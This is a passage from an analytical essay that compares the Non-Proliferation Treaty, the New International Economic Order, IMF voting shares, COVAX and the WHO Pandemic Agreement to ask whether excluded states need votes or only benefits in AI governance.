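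India therefore got many of the benefits without accepting the unequal rights. In May 2026, the treaty's members from the Non-Aligned Movement, to which India also belongs, complained that some nuclear-weapon states had helped countries outside the treaty. Their complaint is reasonable, because a benefit that non-members can also get is no longer much of a reward for joining.

### Why almost everyone joined anyway

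Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, have never joined the treaty. This is good evidence that most governments thought the bargain was worth accepting. But it doesn't show that they joined for the technology, because members also gained security from their neighbours' restraint.

Suppose two neighbouring states can each build a bomb. Having a bomb is worth 10 to a state, but it is 30 worse off if the other has one. If both build, each is therefore 20 worse off than if neither does. Peaceful nuclear help worth 1 to each state that renounces the bomb would raise that difference only to 21. The help is also too small to stop either state from cheating, since a secret bomb would still be worth 10. Inspections can stop cheating if they reveal it in time for the other state to respond.

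Three states that joined the treaty late fit this example, because their security had changed much more than the benefits on offer. Argentina and Brazil stayed out for decades while each worried about the other's nuclear programme. In 1991 they agreed to inspect each other, and both joined later that decade. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them as the Cold War and its own border conflicts ended, and joined in 1991.

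Benefits did sometimes matter. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 under pressure from the United States and from Canada, which was selling it a reactor. But South Korea also depended on American troops for its defence, so it risked losing more than the reactor. Many other countries had no realistic prospect of building a bomb and gave up little by signing.

The NPT is weak evidence that benefits alone can settle a complaint about unequal rights, because its non-nuclear members got not only technology but also their neighbours' restraint and a promise that the inequality would one day end. An excluded state that accepted AI benefits while the leading states kept building whatever they liked would get only the technology.

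### The conference that failed over Iran

About every five years, NPT members hold a conference to review the treaty and try to agree on a final document. They failed to agree in 2015, in 2022 and again on 22 May 2026. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, describe four weeks of talks that failed mainly because of a line saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told them that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused to accept this and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the document forward because he saw no consensus.

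The earlier conferences had failed over a proposed meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction and over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. None of the three failed because rich countries had offered too little technology or money.

The dispute over Iran does involve Article IV, though, because Iran says the article protects its right to enrich uranium. Goodman replies that the right covers only peaceful programmes that inspectors can check, and that in 2003 the IAEA confirmed Iran had hidden some of its nuclear work. Pandey (2026) writes in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?* that by 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, far above what a power reactor needs. An unlimited right to enrich would have left inspectors and other countries very little time to react.

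Many members were more disappointed about disarmament. The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about almost everything else, but Flatoff and Kimball report that they worked together to remove commitments to specific steps that would have reduced their own arsenals. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what disappeared from the drafts, including criticism of states that were modernising and expanding their arsenals, and a statement that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely.

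That statement was about the promise the other members had relied on in 1995, when they gave up the chance to let the treaty expire. They can still leave on three months' notice, and Pandey cites Iranian media reports of a bill to withdraw. But a country that left would risk sanctions and might lose its neighbours' restraint. The five know this, so they can postpone disarmament for a long time before many members decide they would be safer outside the treaty.

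## Votes or aid? The New International Economic Order

The governments that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted unequal rights and received some benefits in return. Four years after the treaty took effect, many of them asked for both more benefits and more equal rights, in a programme they called the New International Economic Order. It was probably the most ambitious attempt developing countries have made to change who makes decisions about the world economy, and most of it failed.

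Developing countries got their opportunity in late 1973, when OPEC, a group of oil-exporting countries, roughly quadrupled the price of oil. *A Moment of Possibility* (Nicholls, 2019) explains that Algeria's president, Houari Boumédiène, used a proposal for a conference on oil prices to push for a much wider one. On 1 May 1974 a special session of the UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration and a Programme of Action without a vote.

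### What developing countries asked for

The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order* sets out 20 principles, and the Programme lists demands based on them. Many of the demands were for benefits. Developing countries wanted more aid, debt relief, technology on better terms, and higher, steadier prices for their raw material exports. In 1970 the UN had set rich countries a target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid by the middle of the decade. The Programme called for them to reach it faster and, if possible, exceed it.

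Developing countries also wanted decision rights. They asked to take part in every stage of reforming the world's monetary system and wanted the World Bank to adopt "a more equitable pattern of voting rights". The Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, gave most of the votes to the countries that had paid in the most.

Other demands were for control at home, with every state having full authority to regulate foreign companies on its territory and to control its natural resources, including by nationalising them. This would give Zambia, for example, power over its own copper mines but no say in anyone else's decisions, so it resembles technological self-determination more than a vote.

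The order and wording of the texts give some idea of how these demands ranked, though neither text contains an explicit ranking. Among the Declaration's principles, the equality of states comes first, equal participation in solving world economic problems third, control of resources fifth, fair prices tenth, and access to technology sixteenth. The Programme, which sets out actions to take, starts with raw materials. Its urgent measures on finance put the aid target first and votes at the World Bank third. The aid target also had a number and a date, which the demand for votes lacked.

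So control and participation were the leading principles, but the practical business dealt first with benefits. *Legal Aspects of the New International Economic Order* quotes Julius Nyerere, the president of Tanzania, who combined both concerns in 1974 when he said poor nations must be able to develop "according to their own interests" and to benefit from their own efforts.

### The vote on the Charter

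In December 1974 the UN General Assembly adopted a longer statement, the *Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States*, by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. The United States, Britain, West Germany, Belgium, Denmark and Luxembourg voted against it. A committee had voted on most of the articles separately six days earlier, and the UN General Assembly's *1648th meeting* (1974) records the results.

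| Provision | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| More aid (Article 22) | 131 | 0 | 0 |
| Access to technology (Article 13) | 129 | 0 | 0 |
| A full part in world economic decisions (Article 10) | 129 | 0 | 0 |
| Full control of a state's own wealth and resources (Article 2) | 119 | 9 | 3 |
| Nationalising foreign property (Article 2) | 104 | 16 | 6 |

No state voted against the articles on aid or participation, probably because neither required any state to give more money or give up votes. Article 22 sets no figure for the extra aid that rich countries should try to give. Article 10 gives every state a right to take part in decisions through international organisations "in accordance with their existing and evolving rules", and the IMF's existing rules gave the United States far more votes than any other country. The same sentence gives every state a right to share fairly in the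 resulting benefits, so its sponsors evidently did not see benefits and participation as alternatives.

Rich countries fought hardest over nationalisation. Under the Charter, a government that takes over a foreign company's mine should pay "appropriate compensation", but its own courts decide any dispute over the amount. The United States wanted international law to apply as well.

The Charter was not binding, since General Assembly resolutions of this kind are only recommendations. China voted for it but warned, in the UN General Assembly's *2315th Plenary Meeting* (1974), that it would be "only a text on paper" without further struggle.

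### How rich countries answered

On the night the Assembly adopted the Declaration, several rich countries explained their objections. According to the UN General Assembly's *2229th Plenary Meeting* (1974), the American ambassador, John Scali, objected to the Assembly making recommendations on matters that he thought "should be left to the IMF", including the reform of financial institutions. West Germany did not want to preempt the World Bank's review of how it made decisions. Both objections referred the demand to institutions where rich countries held most of the votes and could refuse it.

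They were more open to giving aid. Scali promised that the United States would contribute substantially to helping the poorest countries, and the European Community wanted to give more, though it ruled out any automatic transfer of its tax revenue. The historian Victor McFarland argues in *The New International Economic Order, Interdependence, and Globalization* that Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, feared being isolated at the UN. Kissinger therefore expressed sympathy with the programme's general aims while working to divide the developing countries and block the parts he found most threatening.

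### What became of the benefits

Sweden's delegate told the Assembly that meeting the aid target of 0.7% of national income would give poorer countries about $8 billion more within a year. Sweden, the Netherlands, Norway and Denmark all reached the target during the 1970s, but the United States never accepted it. Rich donors together gave about a third of 1% of their national income in 1974 and 0.33% in 2024. The 2024 total was about $212 billion, and meeting the target would have required about $450 billion.

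Britain reached the 0.7% target in 2013 and made it a legal duty in 2015, but cut aid to 0.5% in 2021. In 2025 the government announced a further cut to 0.3% by 2027, to pay for defence. Parliament could debate these cuts, but the people who depended on the aid had no vote in British elections.

In 1976 the staff of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, proposed a Common Fund of about $6 billion to finance buffer stocks of commodities. To steady prices, a manager would add to these stocks when prices were low and sell from them when prices were high. By the time governments signed an agreement in 1980, the sum had shrunk to $400 million. Nicholls reports that the Fund did not have enough members and money to start until 1988, after the Soviet Union agreed to join.

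Developing countries got about 47% of the votes in the Common Fund for Commodities, against about 42% for the rich countries. But the Fund never financed a buffer stock. The United Nations' *Agreement Establishing the Common Fund for Commodities* (2026) records that amendments removed this task from the Fund's functions on 10 January 2026.

Talks on a code of conduct for technology transfer stopped in 1985 without agreement.

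### What became of the demands for power

Control over resources was the most successful demand. Kuwait, Venezuela and Saudi Arabia had all taken over their main oil companies by 1980. They could do this because the oil was on their territory and they did not need majority approval in Washington. The Charter helped them less than they might have hoped. In 1977 an arbitrator ruled against Libya after it had nationalised two American companies' oil interests. He declined to treat the Charter's compensation rule as law because the main industrial countries had not accepted it.

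Oil also brought its exporters more votes at the IMF. In 1976 the IMF's members agreed to double these countries' combined share of quotas, to about 10%. The combined share of other developing countries stayed roughly the same. The members also raised the majority needed for the most important decisions from 80% to 85%, so that the United States could still block them as its own share fell.

### The end of the negotiations

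The most serious attempt at a bargain was a conference in Paris from 1975 to 1977. Rich countries wanted to discuss energy, and OPEC insisted on discussing development too. Nineteen developing countries negotiated for the rest. Late in the talks, a delegate told Diego Cordovez, a UN official, that only minor details had changed since that round of meetings began, according to a note by Cordovez that Nicholls found. The rich countries finally offered $1 billion for the poorest countries and supported a common fund in principle, but the two sides reached no wider agreement.

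Negotiations then split into separate talks on each part of the programme. According to *The new international economic order stumbled once before* (The Conversation), this strained developing countries' capacity and weakened their unity. In October 1981 President Ronald Reagan told a summit in Cancún, Mexico, that he was willing to keep talking, but *State Rights against Private Capital* (Ogle, 2014) describes his speech as a "clear veto" of most of the demands.

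Debt ended what was left of the campaign for a New International Economic Order. Oil exporters had deposited much of their new income in Western banks, which lent it to developing countries, often at variable interest rates. When the United States raised its rates to fight inflation, the cost of these loans rose sharply. Global Issues' *A Bleak Future 50 Years after the New International Economic Non-order?* (2024) argues that missed aid targets and unreformed financial institutions had forced countries to borrow on such terms. That probably explains part of the borrowing, but some governments also borrowed because loans were cheap and came with few conditions.

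In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not keep up its debt payments, and dozens of countries soon needed help. They turned to the IMF, where they had asked for more votes eight years earlier. The IMF lent to them on condition that they cut spending and changed their economic policies.

The debtors did have some power. America's largest banks had lent more than their entire capital to Latin American governments and companies, so a joint default could have ruined the banks. But creditors negotiated with each country separately, and the larger debtors hoped to get better terms by staying out of a common front.

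### A fund with equal votes

The International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), which lends to poor farming regions and began work in 1977, did share votes equally among three groups of countries. IFAD's *Voting Rights of Member States and Membership of the Executive Board* (2005) explains that rich donors, oil exporters and other developing countries each had 600 of its 1,800 votes. The first two groups divided most of their votes according to contributions, while the third divided its votes equally among its members. Any two groups together had two thirds of the votes, so rich donors could not pass anything alone. Wetzell (1985) called the arrangement new and unique.

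IFAD worked because OPEC members provided more than two fifths of the first $1 billion. After oil prices fell in the 1980s, they could no longer afford this, and rich countries did not want to make up the difference. IFAD's first replenishment raised about $1.1 billion and its second only about $490 million. Recipients could use their votes to influence how IFAD spent its money, but not to make anyone contribute.

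In 1997 IFAD linked votes to contributions, partly to encourage members to pay more. It guaranteed recipient members at least a third of all votes regardless of what they paid.

| Group | Share of votes until 1997 | Share in May 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Rich donors | 33.3% | 45.0% |
| Oil exporters | 33.3% | 17.1% |
| Other developing countries | 33.3% | 37.9% |

The oil exporters' share of the votes at IFAD fell by almost half, while the recipients' share grew slightly. In 2005 the two groups together had 55% of the votes at IFAD but only about 40% at the International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that lends to the poorest countries. According to IFAD's *Voting Rights*, the recipients still have their guaranteed third of the votes, and members usually decide by consensus.

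But IFAD is small. It now raises between $1 billion and $2 billion from its members every three years, while the IMF can lend about $1 trillion. Rich countries may have found equal votes easier to accept where they had less to lose.

### The IMF's blocking share

Each IMF member has a quota, which depends mainly on the size of its economy. The quota determines how much the member pays in, influences how much it can borrow, and provides most of its votes. Every member also gets the same small number of basic votes. The United States has about 16.5% of all votes, Japan and China about 6.1% each, Germany 5.3%, and Britain and France 4.0% each. Malawi has about 0.06%.

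Changing the IMF's quotas or its founding agreement requires 85% of the votes. The other members together hold about 83.5%, so neither change can pass without American consent. The United States cannot block an ordinary loan with its votes alone, because a loan needs only a majority of the votes cast.

Governments agreed in 2010 to move about six percentage points of IMF quota to large developing economies such as China and India. They hoped the change would take effect by October 2012, but the US Congress did not approve it until December 2015, so it started more than three years late. The latest reform, agreed in December 2023, increases every quota by half, which leaves each country's share the same. In 2024 the IMF gave sub-Saharan Africa a third seat on its executive board but no additional votes.

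### What a seat is worth

Countries with more votes receive more from the IMF, but the votes may not be the reason. The economists Robert Barro and Jong-Wha Lee, in *IMF Programs: Who Is Chosen and What Are the Effects?* (2005), found that loans were larger and more likely for countries with bigger quotas, more of their nationals on the IMF's staff, and closer ties to the United States and Europe. A bigger quota gives a country more votes, but it also raises the limit on what the country can borrow, so it could lead to larger loans even if nobody used a vote to get them.

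Rotating seats provide a better test, because researchers can compare the same country with and without one. Ashwin Kaja and Eric Werker's *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance* (2010) found that a developing country received roughly twice as much from the World Bank's main lending arm, about $60 million extra, when one of its own nationals served on the Bank's board. It found no such gain in the Bank's loans to the poorest countries, where a formula guides how much each receives. Kaja and Werker thought informal influence in the boardroom was a more likely explanation for the extra money than formal votes.

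A country can also gain from a seat because others want to buy its vote. Ten of the UN Security Council's 15 members serve two-year terms and cannot serve consecutive ones. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that a country's aid from the United States rose by 59% while it was a member, and its aid from the UN by 8%. The increase was larger in years when the Council had important decisions to make, and it disappeared soon after the country left. *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015), by Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland, studied up to 314 IMF loan programmes from 1992 to 2008 and found that Council members faced about 30% fewer conditions.

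A temporary seat on the Council gives Ghana a vote that Washington cares about for two years, but no formal power over the American aid budget or the IMF. The extra aid may not help ordinary people much. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith found in 2010 that the economies of elected members shrank by 3.5% over four years relative to those of similar countries, with the worst results in non-democracies.

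Governments can get similar favours without a vote. Egypt joined the American-led coalition against Iraq in 1990, and other governments then cancelled about half of the debt it owed them. Mexico received a financial rescue of about $50 billion in 1995, largely because its collapse would have hurt the United States and American investors.

### Two readings of the failure

Most historians think the New International Economic Order failed because its supporters lacked the power to achieve it. Only the oil exporters had something rich countries urgently needed, and they were the ones who gained votes at the IMF. The other supporters could win any vote in the General Assembly, but had little to withhold if rich countries ignored the result. On this reading, they should have built their bargaining power before asking for institutions that would share power.

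Nicholls disagrees that failure was inevitable, arguing that the alliance could have worked if OPEC had used its oil money to finance the Common Fund. UNCTAD's secretary-general, Gamani Corea, recalled asking the Saudi oil minister about this and being told that he had no objection if the investment was safe and paid an adequate return. By 1977 the world economy had steadied, and Nicholls thinks OPEC then saw less reason to risk its money on a new system. The timing fits, though he admits that nobody can know what OPEC would have done if the crisis had continued. Even on his account, success still depended on leverage that most developing countries did not control.

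Others emphasise what rich countries chose to do. Svetličič (2022) quotes the historian Nils Gilman, who blames the NIEO's failure on a deliberate strategy by Northern leaders, made worse by the South's own choices. This supports a second reading, that rich countries found it easy to withhold benefits when developing countries had no vote over them. Rich countries missed the aid target for 50 years without any penalty, and they helped shrink the Common Fund before it opened. In the franchise model, the poor can rely on future payments because they gain the power to tax, but developing countries never gained a comparable power over rich countries' aid budgets.

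IFAD counts against the second reading, because its recipients had votes and its funding still fell. But those votes were over how the money was spent. The second reading can still hold if the votes that matter are those that decide how much others must pay. Developing countries had a majority of such votes in the General Assembly, which sets what each member must contribute to the UN's regular budget. But most aid was voluntary, so they could not vote on how much donors gave. A seabed regime that governments were negotiating in the same period would have come closer to giving them power over what others paid.

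The two readings imply different AI strategies for excluded states. If leverage matters most, DR Congo should bargain with its cobalt, and India with access to its market, before putting much effort into winning board seats. If votes matter most, excluded states should be wary of any AI fund whose donors can decide each year how much to give, even if the first payments are generous.

To decide between the readings, researchers need cases where votes changed and leverage did not. The World Bank's rotating seats are the closest so far. They suggest that a seat helps a country get a larger share of the money the institution already has, but they do not show whether votes help keep the institution funded. Comparing IFAD with the International Development Association during the aid cuts of the 1980s might show whether IFAD's recipients, who held a third of the votes, protected their loan terms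 better. The IMF's 2016 quota shift offers another test, since some countries gained votes on a fixed date. But China and India, two of the main winners, do not borrow from the IMF, so there may be too few cases to learn much.

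## Do benefits arrive without a vote? COVAX and vaccine factories

COVAX was an international scheme to buy Covid-19 vaccines and share them among countries. Almost all poor countries wanted the vaccines, but they had very little say in how the scheme worked. Its record is therefore some of the best evidence on whether benefits arrive when the recipients have no vote.

### How COVAX worked

When governments began ordering vaccines in 2020, nobody knew which ones would work, and a country that ordered from only one company could end up without a working vaccine. COVAX's founders planned to spread this risk by ordering from several companies on behalf of every member. *COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine inequity* (de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng, 2022) reports that 177 countries took part and that COVAX signed contracts with manufacturers while they were still developing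 their vaccines.

Richer members of COVAX paid for their own doses, and donors paid for those of 92 lower-income economies. COVAX first aimed to cover 20% of each country's people, starting with health workers and the people most at risk. Richer members could turn down a particular vaccine without losing their share of the others, which suited countries that had already ordered doses directly from a manufacturer.

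The original plan for COVAX was to share doses according to public health need, without separate terms for rich and poor countries. *The Role of Global Health Partnerships in Achieving Vaccine Equity* (Nunes, 2022), a London School of Hygiene thesis based on documents and interviews, traces the idea to a March 2020 paper by Richard Hatchett, who ran CEPI, an organisation that funds new vaccines. By September, the terms differed by countries' income. Some interviewees thought this undermined a scheme meant to avoid a scramble for vaccines, while others thought rich countries would never have joined without separate terms.

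### Who took the decisions

CEPI and Gavi, the vaccine alliance, designed most of COVAX between May and August 2020 and presented the design to their own boards. CEPI took charge of developing and making vaccines, Gavi of buying and delivering them, and the World Health Organization (WHO) of policy and allocation. Before launching the fund for subsidised doses in June, Gavi consulted the Gates Foundation, the World Bank, academics and the consultancy McKinsey, among others. Nunes found no representatives of the 92 economies among those consulted.

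Gavi's Board had the final say. Developing countries' governments held five of its 28 seats, so recipients could vote, but they needed many allies to win. COVAX also had a group for the subsidised countries, but they shared it with donors, and it could only give advice. Even the Board seats may have given recipients little influence. In September 2021, more than a year after COVAX began, a Gavi committee noted that Board members still differed in how well they understood COVAX.

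Donors better understood how useful a seat could be. Nunes cites a document that urged the US government to fund CEPI to gain an early seat and influence over CEPI's decisions.

Gavi and WHO staff used an algorithm to propose how to divide each batch of vaccine, based on population, vaccination coverage and the capacity to give injections. Twelve independent experts checked the proposal, and no government voted on it. This was probably fairer than a vote among governments, as long as donors did not interfere with the algorithm.

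### What arrived, and when

COVAX's first international shipment brought 600,000 doses to Ghana on 24 February 2021, eleven weeks after Britain began vaccinating. The table combines figures from de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng with later ones from Gavi (2023) and from Gavi's summary of a 2025 evaluation.

| Date | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | Doses delivered by COVAX, against a target of 2 billion | 910 million |
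| End of 2021 | People with at least one dose in low-income countries | 8.5% |
| End of 2021 | People with at least one dose in upper-middle- and high-income countries | 76–78% |
| October 2023 | Doses delivered by COVAX | 1.97 billion |
| End of 2023 | People with at least one dose in low-income countries | 36.1% |

COVAX therefore came close to its 2021 target almost two years late. The 92 subsidised economies, home to about 4 billion people, received 819 million of the doses it delivered in 2021. That was enough to give two doses to roughly a tenth of their people, half the share COVAX first aimed to cover.

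Even so, the scheme saved many lives. Health Policy Watch's *COVAX vaccines helped avert 2.7 million COVID deaths* reports modelling by Imperial College London, which covers the 92 economies up to the end of 2022. Gavi cites an estimate that all Covid vaccines prevented 13.3 million deaths there, so COVAX accounted for about a fifth. Without COVAX, some of those countries might have found other doses, but the poorest had few alternatives, and COVAX supplied 74% of the doses in low-income countries. These figures count against the view that recipients need a vote before they can gain much from a scheme.

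Oliver Watson and colleagues, also at Imperial, estimated in *Global Impact of the First Year of COVID-19 Vaccination* (2022) that vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries if every country had reached 20% coverage by the end of 2021.

### Which failures a vote could have prevented

COVAX was late partly because rich countries placed their own orders before it had the money to compete. The US government invested well over $15 billion in its own vaccine programme, while CEPI committed about $1.2 billion. Giving recipients votes would not have raised the money sooner. Recipients had votes at IFAD, the farming fund, but its donors still cut their contributions.

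African governments tried borrowing to buy vaccines instead of waiting for donors. In March 2021 the African Union ordered 220 million doses from Johnson & Johnson, backed by a $2 billion guarantee from the African Export-Import Bank. Regular shipments did not begin until August because other buyers had ordered first.

A vote at COVAX could not have stopped Britain or the United States from buying vaccine for themselves, either. Gavi regarded such behaviour as "beyond the Facility's control". If recipients had helped to write the rules in mid-2020, they could have demanded that any rich member that got vaccine early give some of it to COVAX. One person who worked on the scheme told Nunes that they would probably require this if they could start again. But a rich country might have refused to join on those terms.

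India's export halt is an even harder case for supporters of a vote. COVAX had expected most of its AstraZeneca vaccine to come from the Serum Institute of India. In March 2021, as infections surged, India kept the doses at home, and deliveries to COVAX did not resume until November. India was one of the 92 economies and had about a third of their people. If recipients had controlled COVAX, India would have shared that control and would almost certainly still have kept the doses, since Covid was soon killing thousands of Indians a day. A board with more recipients might have insisted on a second large supplier, but there were few to choose from.

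Weak governance is the cause that votes were most likely to fix. When its own orders fell through, COVAX came to rely on donated doses, which made up 60% of what it delivered in 2021. It had asked donors to give early, in large and predictable amounts, and without choosing the recipients. De Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng found that donors repeatedly ignored these principles, and COVAX had no means of enforcing them:

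- More than half of the doses donated through COVAX in 2021 arrived in the last six weeks of the year.
- Britain delivered 22% of what it had pledged by then and the United States 43%. Only Belgium, Denmark and Sweden delivered everything.
- Two thirds of donated doses had less than three months left before they expired, according to WHO's director-general.
- Donors had reserved 75% of donated doses for particular recipients by October 2021, according to a report in *The Lancet* based on Gavi's figures. Until mid-November, all of Spain's donations through COVAX went to Latin America.

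A board led by recipients could have refused earmarked doses, or at least publicly named the donors that broke their promises. Gavi was reluctant to criticise donors. One person from a global health partnership told Nunes that doing so in public was "a good way for that cheque to never show up". Recipients would have faced the same difficulty, because donors could bypass COVAX and already sent 30% of their donated doses directly to countries they chose. In December 2021 alone, poor countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly because the doses were about to expire. They did not need a vote to refuse them, but refusing did not get them better doses.

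If recipients had had more votes, they would probably have received doses further from their expiry dates and more notice of deliveries, but not many more doses in the first half of 2021, when supply was scarcest. Itad, one of the firms that evaluated COVAX, concluded that poorer countries must have meaningful participation in decisions. It also recommended raising money between crises and investing in regional manufacturing, which would have done more to reduce the delay.

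### The right to copy a vaccine

One of Nunes's interviewees pointed out that the places that got vaccines early were China, India, Europe and the United States. All had vaccine factories, and all restricted exports for a time. Many other governments concluded that they needed to make their own vaccines, as some now conclude about AI.

In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) suspend patents and some other intellectual property rules for Covid products. Britain, Switzerland, Germany and Japan opposed the proposal. In May 2021 President Joe Biden announced that the United States would support a waiver for vaccines, but Germany still objected. Germany had a lot of money at stake. Reuters reported that the German vaccine company BioNTech could by itself add 0.5% to the country's output that year.

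Opponents also had a practical argument. Few factories could make vaccine to the necessary standard, and those that could were short of filters, bags and glass vials. A waiver protects a company from being sued for copying a vaccine, but it does not require anyone to explain how to produce it.

Each WTO member has the same formal say, but members decide by consensus. Developing countries could therefore block changes to the rules but could not make one over other members' objections. A few governments held up a proposal that more than 100 supported. In June 2022, members agreed on something much narrower. For five years, developing countries may let local companies make patented Covid vaccines without the owner's consent, and may export more of them than the usual rules allow. The decision left out tests and treatments, and it came when vaccines were already plentiful. No government has announced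 using it.

### Factories without orders

Having a vaccine factory did not guarantee a country doses. In 2021 the South African company Aspen was filling vials with Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, and Johnson & Johnson sent millions of those doses to Europe while most South Africans were still waiting for a shot. *The New York Times* reported that South Africa had signed a contract that barred it from restricting exports.

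WHO tried to spread the know-how as well. In 2021 it backed a hub in Cape Town where a small company, Afrigen, would learn to make mRNA vaccines and then teach others. Moderna had promised not to enforce its Covid patents during the pandemic, but it did not share its methods, so Afrigen's scientists worked from published information. They had made small batches of their own version of Moderna's vaccine by early 2022, too late to help in the worst of the pandemic. The hub's 15 partner manufacturers, in countries from Argentina to Vietnam, now hope to use the method against other diseases, such as tuberculosis.

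In April 2021, the African Union set a larger goal of having African factories make 60% of the vaccines the continent uses by 2040, up from about 1%. Its planners hoped to reach 10% by 2025, but Africa fell far short. Progress has been slow, but in November 2025 the South African company Biovac began the first human trial of its cholera vaccine, which could be ready for use by 2028.

The bigger difficulty is finding customers. In March 2022 Aspen won the right to sell Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in Africa under its own brand, but received no orders. Moderna planned a factory in Kenya costing up to $500 million and paused the project in 2024 because African demand for Covid vaccine had collapsed.

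Routine childhood vaccines could keep a plant busy between pandemics, but Indian companies already make them cheaply and in huge quantities. Gavi pays for these vaccines in most low-income African countries, so its buying rules largely determine whether a new African plant can survive. A vote on how Gavi spends its money could therefore matter a great deal. In 2024 Gavi launched a scheme worth up to $1.2 billion over ten years, which pays African manufacturers when WHO approves a vaccine and again when they win orders. The extra money buys a second source of supply for the next emergency, but an African health minister could reasonably ask whether it would save more lives if spent on nurses.

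### What the pathogens are worth

In the argument over patents, developing countries had little to offer in return for what they wanted. They have more to offer when a new disease appears on their territory, because companies need samples of the virus, or its genetic sequence, to design vaccines and tests.

Indonesia used this advantage in 2007. It stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian virus to develop a vaccine that few Indonesians were likely to get. Four years later, governments agreed on a framework for pandemic flu under which manufacturers sign contracts promising WHO a share of their products.

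The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025, would extend this idea to other diseases. Under the text that WHO put to its members, participating manufacturers would sign binding contracts to give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices. Health workers worldwide gave 9.25 billion doses of Covid vaccine in 2021. A fifth of that is 1.85 billion, about twice what COVAX delivered that year, and the donated half alone would have slightly exceeded COVAX's deliveries. WHO would receive the doses as factories made them, so poor countries would not have to wait for rich ones to finish.

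Developing countries did less well on know-how. The agreement asks governments to promote the transfer of technology only "as mutually agreed", so a company can refuse. BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty* calls this clause extremely contentious, because countries with large drug industries feared that compulsory transfers would harm research. The firm percentages appear in the article on pathogens, perhaps because developing countries had something to trade there.

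None of this is in force. WHO will open the agreement for signature only after its members adopt an annex on how the exchange of pathogens and benefits will work (WHO, 2025). At least 60 countries must then join for it to take effect (Greenup and Morich, 2025, *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*). The annex was due in May 2026, but on 22 May WHO's members gave negotiators another year.

Negotiators are mainly arguing about when a company should become bound to give something back. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares two proposals. Under the African countries' model, the countries that provided samples and raw data would keep control of them, and companies would sign a contract with WHO before getting access. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different terms for different users. It worries that full obligations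 from the earliest stage of research would slow scientists down, burden small companies and encourage people to avoid the system.

In September, almost every regional group that spoke at the opening of the talks demanded standard contracts. The EU's chief negotiator had criticised this as a "transactional approach", according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026). Indonesia replied that there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had committed to. The round ended without consensus, though delegations said positions were converging (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

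Delegates plainly had COVAX in mind in November. Indonesia, speaking for a group of mostly developing countries, said no country wanted its response to the next pandemic "to depend on charity" (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). Those talks also ended without an annex. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

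So far, developing countries have used their control of pathogens to win a promise of 20% and, in the May 2026 decision, an explicit instruction to negotiators to develop binding contracts. That is more than they got by asking for patents. But they have not turned the promise into an agreement that anyone can sign, and some of their allies doubt that pathogens give them much bargaining power.

Love (2026) argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that withholding a pathogen gives a country no reliable leverage, because a company can often get the same pathogen from another source. For example, Chinese scientists posted the Covid virus's sequence online in January 2020, and within days Moderna had designed a vaccine from it without needing a sample. A country that withholds a sequence during an outbreak also delays the vaccine its own people need. Data for training AI gives similarly weak leverage,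 because a country has little left to withhold once a developer has copied the data.

Love would have governments approve or buy a pandemic vaccine only if its maker shared some of it, so nobody would need to prove which sample the company had used. This is a good idea for governments with large markets, but if Malawi refused to approve a vaccine, the manufacturer would lose few sales and Malawians would go without. The plan would therefore need rich countries to impose the condition on their own companies, or large developing countries to act together. Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and Mexico all belong to the group Indonesia was speaking for, and few manufacturers could afford to lose all five markets.

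WHO's resolution urges governments to follow the agreement's terms "on a voluntary basis" if another pandemic starts before the agreement takes effect. Donors' promises to COVAX were also voluntary.

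## Who controls today's AI programmes for developing countries

Most AI programmes for developing countries rest on voluntary promises, as COVAX did. Governments, companies and the UN have announced many such programmes since 2023. Some are gifts, and others are sales that come with a government loan. Developing countries can usually turn down an offer, but they seldom help design it.

### From American grants to American exports

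In September 2024, the US State Department and eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI. Together they pledged more than $100 million, about what Anthropic now spends on computing power and infrastructure each day. The pledge covers computing credits, access to models, training and help with local data.

Two months later Donald Trump won the presidency, and his administration later cut much of American foreign aid. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes cuts to the State Department's staff and budget for cyber diplomacy. The United States also left the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build cyber skills. The State Department does not appear to have published a total for what the 2024 partnership delivered.

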